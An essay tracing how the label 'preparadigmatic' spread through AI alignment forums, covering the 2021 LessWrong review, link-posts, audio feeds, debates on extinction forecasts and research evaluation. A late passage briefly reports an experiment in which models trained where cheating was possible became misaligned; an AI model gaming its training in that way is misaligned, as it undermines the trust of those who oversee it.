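Every year LessWrong members look back at older posts and vote on which have held up. The review of posts from 2021 began in late 2022 with a nomination round in which 139 people cast 1,815 votes, according to *The 2021 Review Phase*. A nominated post then needed at least one written review to reach the final ballot, and 149 of the 452 nominated posts got one.

The career guide could easily have dropped out at this stage. One of its two reviewers said they were writing quickly because nobody had reviewed it yet.

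The final vote had 238 participants. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, from February 2023, ranked *Selection Theorems* 25th, "Frame Control" 47th, the Yudkowsky discussion 58th and the career guide 91st. The last three were the most popular posts of November 2021, but they all finished behind *Selection Theorems*, which had less than half their karma. The review evidently measured something different from the first wave of votes. Practical advice about grants may also have been less useful by then, while a research programme that hardly anyone had tried was still open to pursue.

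Raemon, the LessWrong team member who ran the review, awarded money mainly by a score that gave triple weight to votes from members with at least 1,000 karma. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, *Selection Theorems* won $400 and the career guide won nothing. Voters had no general objection to Wentworth, who earned $2,800 in all, more than any other author. Raemon also chose some prizes personally, including $100 for Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which had fallen below the cutoff. Raemon admitted to not really understanding the theory, but got "a taste of something that will one day be important" whenever someone tried to explain it.

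The review did reward one post that used the word, Wentworth's *The Plan*, which came 22nd and also won $400. But that post uses the word in a forecast, whereas the career guide has a section arguing for it.

No editor or reviewer commented on the term in either post. The guide's first reviewer had sent it to several people and valued it for giving them a "practical sense" of independent work, especially conceptual research, where it is least obvious how to start. The second liked that it explained the problems the field faced and called it a good introduction to "the John Wentworth worldview". That description was the closest either reviewer came to discussing the label, and it presented the guide's contents as one researcher's view. The second reviewer also wanted to hear from someone who had started research because of the guide, whose review would have been better evidence of its influence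 than any score.

The reviews of *Selection Theorems* discuss whether the research is promising. A reviewer posting as Vika called the research one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applied directly to machine-learning systems. *Selection Theorems* now has a "Best of LessWrong 2021" banner, which will probably keep attracting readers. Thomas Kwa wanted to review the post a year later, but that round covered only posts from 2022.

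### Summaries, link-posts and audio

Rohin Shah drafted a summary of *Selection Theorems* for his Alignment Newsletter and posted it under the original for correction. Wentworth objected that the draft presented the theorems as a way to predict what AI systems would be like, whereas he expected them to be most useful for understanding human values. Shah then rewrote the summary. Neither version describes the state of the field, and the original post does not use the term "preparadigmatic".

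The Alignment Newsletter may have helped Wentworth's career guide indirectly. In July 2022, issue 173 strongly recommended a longer guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith, which links to Wentworth's. A subscriber would have had to follow two links to reach the term. The newsletter had published nothing between late January and early July, the period when two other career guides and the announcement of Refine linked to Wentworth's guide.

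*Selection Theorems* also reached people through retellings. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an entry in a 2022 contest run by effective altruists at UC Berkeley, explains the idea with two mopping robots. The first wants the floor polished, but once it has applied the polish it wants the polish gone, so it never finishes the room. If someone holds a photograph of another room in front of its camera, it behaves as if it has moved. The second robot finishes and moves on, and it recognises that a photograph is blocking its view. A designer who keeps the better prototypes will end up with agents built more like the second. Wentworth corrected a technical point in the entry but thought it was probably the best-written one he had seen.

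The entry's author hoped that the theorems would help with "our general confusion about the nature of agency" and thought new paradigms for understanding agency might be a couple of good insights away. This is close to Wentworth's description of a preparadigmatic field, though the entry doesn't use the word "preparadigmatic". In May 2022, Wentworth also discussed selection theorems on AXRP, an interview podcast about AI alignment, in the episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

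The clearest case of someone passing on the word itself is a link-post, a short summary with a link to the original, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 February (Wagner (2022), in *[Linkpost] How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*). Wagner put "preparadigmatic" in quotation marks and applied it only to the field of agency, whereas Wentworth had also applied it to alignment. He then quoted Wentworth's advice that researchers must explain their frames to create a paradigm and to get paid. His summary left out the reasons for the label, which were Kuhn's passage on optics and the claim that researchers lacked the right frames.

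Few people seem to have noticed. The link-post got 10 points and no comments.

Its low score also kept it out of the automatic audio feeds. Nonlinear, a non-profit, ran a podcast feed of forum posts read by a synthetic voice. Posts needed 25 points on the Effective Altruism Forum or 30 on LessWrong, but there was no minimum for the Alignment Forum, which had few posts. An episode cost about $1, against at least $30 with a human reader. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Announcement* of its own feeds set similar limits, with 30 points for the full feed and 125 for the popular one. Nonlinear stopped in September 2024 because the forums by then had their own audio.

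A score like the career guide's was far above all these limits. Automatic audio gives already popular posts another audience, without anyone checking their claims again. If a popular post calls a field preparadigmatic in passing, that description reaches the new audience along with the advice that made the post popular.

### Links to the career guide

GreaterWrong shows which other posts link to a given post. A copy of the career guide's page stored on 4 May 2024 lists 18. Four of them are second copies of posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which leaves 14:

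| Kind of post | Number | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Career guides | 3 | Advice for people who want to work on AI safety |
| Training programmes | 2 | Announcements from MATS |
| Incubator | 1 | Adam Shimi's announcement of Refine |
| Reviews and surveys | 3 | A comparison of alignment charities, an overview of funding, and the results of the 2021 review |
| Other | 5 | Mental-health resources, communication projects, changing the AI industry, a newcomer's hypotheses, and problems in the field |

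Six of the 14 links to the guide were in posts meant to bring people into the field or train them, which suggests that people shared the guide largely as career advice. Two of the links date from 2021, seven from between 28 March and 2 July 2022, and five from 2023.

These posts gave Wentworth's vocabulary more potential readers. They don't show how many people followed the links, or whether those who linked to the guide agreed with its account of the field. Shimi's announcement linked to it without calling alignment preparadigmatic. The results of the 2021 review, which are just a ranked list of titles, included the guide without adopting the word either.

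The list is also incomplete. Its lowest score is 47 points, and it omits the two best-documented cases of someone passing on the label. These are Wagner's link-post, which links to the guide, and a low-scoring series by Cameron Berg, who took the word from Wentworth. Counting the prominent links would therefore be a poor way to find people who learned the word from the guide, though it would be a good measure of the guide's popularity.

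### A field with its own institutions

The word might have caught on without the career guide. Alignment researchers had built much of their field outside universities. They had to explain to newcomers why it had no standard training or obvious place to publish, and they could do so by calling it preparadigmatic.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how this separation arose. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Researchers who expected powerful AI soon also found academic publishing too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences took about three months. People could instead find training, money and readers within their own community, often on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.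 In 2023 Krueger wrote about the reasons researchers outside academia gave him for not using the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write the papers, or they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

This arrangement let researchers with rival frames keep working without settling which frame was best. In the comments on his guide, Wentworth recalled a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications. The two expected to rank the applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved any money. Wentworth thought there was enough funding to support a project based on a plausible view, even if he considered that view probably wrong.

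Another commenter worried that the label was becoming a reason to stay outside academia. They wrote that many people would argue that safety was still preparadigmatic, so some contributions would not fit into journals or conferences. The commenter proposed solving technical problems until safety became an ordinary academic field. They had heard of well-known researchers in another field who avoided safety because they found progress hard to measure.

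Isolation can also make a field look preparadigmatic when it isn't. Transformer reported complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability paid too little attention to mainstream academic venues and reinvented known methods. Unlike Kuhn's early writers on optics, these newcomers started again because they had overlooked existing work. If much of the duplicated effort in alignment had this cause, reading more machine-learning papers would have helped more than inventing new frames.

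The institutional explanation fits the early uses of the label better than Wentworth's influence does. Carrick Flynn had applied the word to AI strategy in 2017, and people were calling alignment preparadigmatic in conversation months before the guide appeared. The 2022 beginners' guides used a psychology dictionary's definition, which need not have come from Wentworth.

But separate institutions do not explain the timing very well. MIRI had worked outside universities for two decades by 2021, yet few written uses of "preparadigmatic" for AI safety are on record from before then. Separate institutions also do not explain why people chose Kuhn's term instead of calling the field young or neglected. Wentworth may have supplied a word to people who already needed a description, as he did for Berg. Others did not use the word, and Transformer's article covers the field's break with academia at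 length without it.

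## How widely the description was accepted by 2023

On 30 April 2023, shminux (2023) wrote in a LessWrong question, *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, that it was "generally accepted in the local AI alignment circles" that the whole field was preparadigmatic in Kuhn's sense. In August 2022, *Disagreements about Alignment* had described the phrase as common. Each is one reader's impression of the forums, and "local" limits shminux's claim to a small part of the people who worked on AI safety. But shminux used the description as a premise, which would be a poor choice if many readers were likely to reject it, and nobody who replied rejected it.

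### Extreme forecasts from an unsettled field

Many people on the forums were very confident either that AI would cause human extinction or that the danger would come to nothing. shminux summarized both sides in terms that were, by shminux's own admission, close to a caricature. The pessimists argued that there were many ways to die, one chance to get it right and no instructions. The optimists argued that earlier disruptive inventions had all turned out well on balance. shminux could follow both arguments but did not see how anyone could be so sure of either without experiments or an established science. It seemed wiser to shminux to assume that one's own reasoning had flaws, even if one couldn't find them.

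Most replies to *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* accepted that the field was unsettled but denied that this ruled out a confident forecast. One commenter compared humanity to a pilot who has lost every control except the throttle. A pilot with only a preparadigmatic understanding of steering by throttle can't say how long the flight will last or where it will end, but can predict that the plane will stop eventually and that few of the ways it could stop are good. Someone asked how the commenter knew that humanity was in that plane, and pointed out that a ship that can't steer ends up bobbing harmlessly. The pilot's pessimism also rests on aeronautics, a mature science, and the commenter named no comparable knowledge about AI.

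Another commenter recommended looking at the structure of the arguments. If every story in which things go well needs many steps to succeed, and there are many separate ways for things to go badly, a person can start at a 50% chance of a bad outcome and end up much higher. As an invented example, suppose there are five independent routes to extinction, each with a 20% chance. Humanity escapes all five only about a third of the time, so extinction is about 67% likely. The total is lower if the routes tend to occur together, and it depends on whether the person listing them is better at imagining disasters than rescues. The commenter required that the process producing the arguments be only somewhat biased. They also preferred forecasts with conditions attached, such as "no near-term giant surprises". shminux replied that there had recently been giant surprises in both directions and would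 probably be more.

In the most mathematical reply, a commenter argued that 10% and 90% are closer together than they look. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 90% (9 to 1) therefore takes evidence that is 81 times likelier if the claim is true. Moving from 0.01% to 1% takes evidence that is 101 times likelier, so the commenter was right that this move needs more evidence, though only slightly more. But evidence of 81 to 1 is still strong, and it is hard to see where it would come from in a field whose members disagree about what their evidence means. The commenter partly conceded this by calling many published probabilities "vibe checks" and suggesting a five-step scale from "almost impossible" to "almost certain" instead.

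Someone who put the chance of extinction at a "fuzzy" 90% or more thought the state of the field was irrelevant, because if most futures end in extinction, a high estimate is correct whatever the experts agree on. They added, admitting that this was an oversimplification, that a person with no idea what will happen should expect the atoms of the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and that almost no such arrangement contains anything people value. Another reader objected that the number of bad outcomes means little unless one knows how likely they are. The same argument, made a thousand years ago, would also have implied that almost certainly nothing of value would exist today.

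In the end shminux accepted any probability between 10% and 90% as reasonable for a preparadigmatic field, and objected only to more confident estimates. The remaining disagreement was mostly about AI. Each confident forecast needed a further premise, such as that an uncontrolled AI is more like a plane than a ship, and calling the field preparadigmatic does not show whether that premise is true.

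### What people meant by it

In a conversation that GreaterWrong dates to 5 September 2023, Ruby and RobertM of the LessWrong team discussed whether people who used the word "preparadigmatic" agreed on what it meant. Ruby had no sense that people had "shared precise models" behind the term, or at least did not know what others meant by it, and thought most of them had not read Kuhn. Thomas Kwa made his complaint about misreadings of Kuhn the same month.

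Ruby had once thought that alignment should aim to become paradigmatic, because research inside a paradigm looks more productive and more people can take part in it. Ruby now thought that finding the right paradigm was at least as much of the work as research inside one, and that alignment should aim to become a field that can create a paradigm, notice when it fails and replace it. RobertM asked whether trying to become paradigmatic would lead to that cycle anyway, since people find the next paradigm by running into the faults of the last one. Ruby thought an existing paradigm could also make people more resistant to change, and did not want alignment to waste time in a bad one. RobertM doubted that anybody could steer a field towards a good paradigm from the top down, and Ruby largely agreed.

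Kuhn's history gives grounds for RobertM's question. Physicists and chemists went through cycles of normal science, crisis and revolution without planning to, and a field can't begin such a cycle until it has its first paradigm.

Ruby proposed improving how researchers judge one another's work. Nobody had built an aligned superintelligence, so researchers couldn't check which work had helped to build one. Ruby coined the term "eigen-evaluation" for what they do instead. It works like Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Researchers gain a good reputation when well-regarded researchers praise their work. Ruby thought the forum could do this better by changing how karma works, publishing a monthly or quarterly journal, or giving people tokens to spend on reviews that would each take 10 to 15 hours.

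RobertM thought a visible ranking based on social opinion could be worse than none, because people would find it easier to work for a high score than to do good research, and readers would follow the majority when they might otherwise have judged for themselves. He wanted signals that stayed as close to reality as possible. Ruby answered that every signal in a collaborative inquiry is social, because people learn about reality through one another.

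Both points are sound, but they apply to different stages of a field. Physicists also rely on colleagues' opinions, but a failed experiment can correct them. RobertM's worry is more serious where experiments can't yet do this, as in the situation Ruby described. A ranking might then produce agreement, and even something that looked like a paradigm, without the solved problem that Kuhn thought should come first.

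A reader proposed testing the community's judgement by finding results from several years ago that researchers now consider progress and checking how highly people rated them at the time, using karma and citations as rough measures. This would show whether opinions were stable, but not whether they were right, because a field that had been consistently wrong would also pass. The reader could think of relatively few cases of progress in alignment and expected others to choose different ones.

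The conversation had 14 points and six comments on GreaterWrong. Most people who used the word probably never saw it.

### An inventory of research agendas

In a long index of AI safety research from late 2023, Gavin, its lead writer, called the field "uncoordinated and only-partially paradigmatic", a more qualified description than shminux's. He had entered the field about five years earlier, when people still called it AGI safety and warned him that it was preparadigmatic. By his account, people were using the word in conversation around 2018, before the exchange under Shimi's essay in 2021.

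Gavin thought the warning had been correct because "the live agendas have changed completely" since then. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because molecular biologists also work on different things from five years ago, often because the earlier projects succeeded. The summary of the index gives a better reason. It describes a field with "nearly no ratchet", the device that stops a wheel from slipping back, meaning that researchers did not know what everyone else was doing, which projects others had abandoned and why, or which ideas had merely acquired new names. This makes it hard for researchers to build on one another's results, as it was for the early writers on optics whom Kuhn described. The cause may still have been poor record-keeping rather than disagreement about fundamentals, and an index can fix only the former.

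The index sorts the research into four groups: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. It roughly estimates that about 1,000 people worked on adjusting the output of language models, for example by training them on human feedback. Perhaps 80 were trying to fully reconstruct the algorithms inside neural networks, and four were studying how language models interact. The people adjusting outputs had common techniques and could compare results, so their work looked more like normal science than the field as a whole did. But Gavin hadn't seen the companies state why they expected those techniques to work on much more capable systems, and had to supply the likely assumptions for them.

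Gavin described the field's actual plan as throwing together a dozen methods that work on systems weaker than AGI, and hoping. "Only-partially paradigmatic" fits this fairly well, because many researchers agreed on how to work with existing models but not on whether success with those models would carry over to AGI.

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout and whose work on power-seeking Shimi had analysed, was more hostile to the word. He thought alignment theorists often used terms like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to protect their ideas from refutation, and he found it suspicious that so many standard ideas made no testable predictions until AI had begun to take off. The critic of MIRI's grant had raised a similar objection years earlier. Turner was objecting to how people used the description, which might still be accurate. His complaint suggests that the word had become familiar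 enough for people to use it as an excuse.

### How to count

All of this is testimony from people who spent a lot of time on the forums. A count of the word would give a firmer idea of how far it had spread, but it would need some care:

1. Search for "preparadigmatic" and "pre-paradigmatic", and for relatives such as Kuhn's "pre-paradigm" and Wentworth's "preparadigmicity".
2. Keep one copy of each text and discard cross-posts, mirrors and transcripts.
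3. Count posts and comments separately, and count a text once however often the word occurs in it.
4. Read each result and note whether the writer applies the word to alignment, disputes it, quotes somebody else or is discussing another field.
5. Divide the number of posts that apply the word to alignment by the number of all alignment posts published that year.

The thread that shminux started shows why the early steps matter. The question and three of the comments spell the word with a hyphen, but the comment about the airliner does not, so a search for one spelling would miss something. Shminux wrote two of the four comments, which is a reason to count authors as well. The question appears on LessWrong, GreaterWrong and the page for Nonlinear's audio version, so a careless count of web search results could include it three times and its comments twice.

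The last step can change the conclusion. Take these invented figures:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that call alignment preparadigmatic | 5 | 40 |
| All alignment posts | 500 | 2,500 |
| Share | 1% | 1.6% |

The word appears in eight times as many posts in the later year, mostly because the forum grew. The small rise in the share of posts using it could be due to chance. If the share had been 1.5% in both years, the expected counts would be seven or eight posts in the earlier year and 37 or 38 in the later one. The actual counts, five and 40, are not far from that.

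The share of alignment posts that call the field preparadigmatic also depends on what counts as an alignment post. Gavin had planned a strictly technical alignment index until people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, because tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, were safety research but not alignment. If the total includes all of that research, the share falls even if nobody has changed their mind. Many writers also have no reason to describe the state of the field. Someone reporting an experiment on one network may agree that alignment is preparadigmatic and never mention it. It would be useful to calculate a second share from only introductions, research agendas and essays about the field.

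Even a careful count of how often people used the word would not show how many accepted the description. People stop repeating what everyone around them already believes, so the description could become rarer as more readers accept it. One commenter on shminux's question suspected that people who are uncertain about extinction speak up less than people who are sure, and the same may be true of opinions about the field. A survey would avoid this problem if it reached researchers at companies and universities as well as forum members. It should ask about each of Kuhn's signs separately, such as whether respondents can name a result that every school of thought treats as a model, because Ruby was probably right that people who accepted the word meant different things by it.

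### Use after 2023

In July 2024, Ruby returned to the question of judging research. *How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) contrasts eigen-evaluation with direct evaluation, in which people can see whether research has achieved its purpose. A commenter thought Ruby had left out another method, in which researchers give reasons why their work will help and argue about which reasons make sense. Ruby counted this as eigen-evaluation, because it ends in agreement without anyone having seen the research succeed. The commenter's distinction is still useful, because an outsider has more reason to trust a group whose members agree after examining the reasons than one whose members agree equally strongly because they deferred to somebody respected.

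The word was still in use in 2025, mainly among people who thought the hardest parts of alignment were being neglected. For example, tsvibt's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* assumes that alignment is "pre-paradigm", meaning that nobody is anywhere near knowing how to look for a solution. The post probably dates from late that year, since its readers were discussing GPT-5. Its meaning differs from Kuhn's. Mathematicians can agree on what would count as a proof of a conjecture while having no idea how to prove it. By tsvibt's definition, a field stays preparadigmatic for as long as its main problem looks hopeless, even if its members agree with each other.

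tsvibt had worked on the problem for about a decade and offered the advice without evidence, as the post openly says. Beginners should read Yudkowsky's less mathematical technical writing and not very much more, because reading could not tell them what the problems were: "There's no list." They should invent proposals for safe AGI and then work out why each one fails, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. The post also complains that when people do learn something about the important questions, others do not build on it. That is closer to Kuhn's idea than the post's own definition is, but tsvibt gave no examples.

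A reader listed recent experiments and asked what counted as proper alignment research. In one experiment, researchers trained models in settings that allowed cheating, and found that this made the models misaligned unless the instructions had presented cheating as acceptable. tsvibt thought some of this was good research, and useful for showing people the risks, but that it barely made sense to call it alignment. tsvibt compared alignment to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece, and said most current experiments were like drawing better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability research, in tsvibt's view, might be like developing ways to grind stone, which could eventually lead to telescopes and, later still, to other lenses that would be of some help. tsvibt likened most of agent foundations to mathematicians playing around, which would lead to calculus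 after a very long time. Another commenter said that researchers at Anthropic could demonstrate things about existing models but had no theory that justified great confidence about future ones.

Whether alignment is described as preparadigmatic depends heavily on which work counts as alignment. The experimenters share methods and build on one another's findings. tsvibt could call alignment preparadigmatic largely because the post excludes most of the experimenters' work from the field.

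The agent-foundations group Dovetail also calls both its own subject and alignment in general preparadigmatic. But according to its glossary, researchers are trying to find a paradigm for a "generally agreed-upon cluster of phenomena and problems". This conflicts with tsvibt's claim that nobody can look up what the problems are. Kwa's advice depends on such shared problems existing.

Some people thought "preparadigmatic" no longer fitted the field. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had concluded that a paradigm had formed around the wrong problems. Another forum writer considered a lot of alignment research comparable to ordinary biology, physics or computer science.
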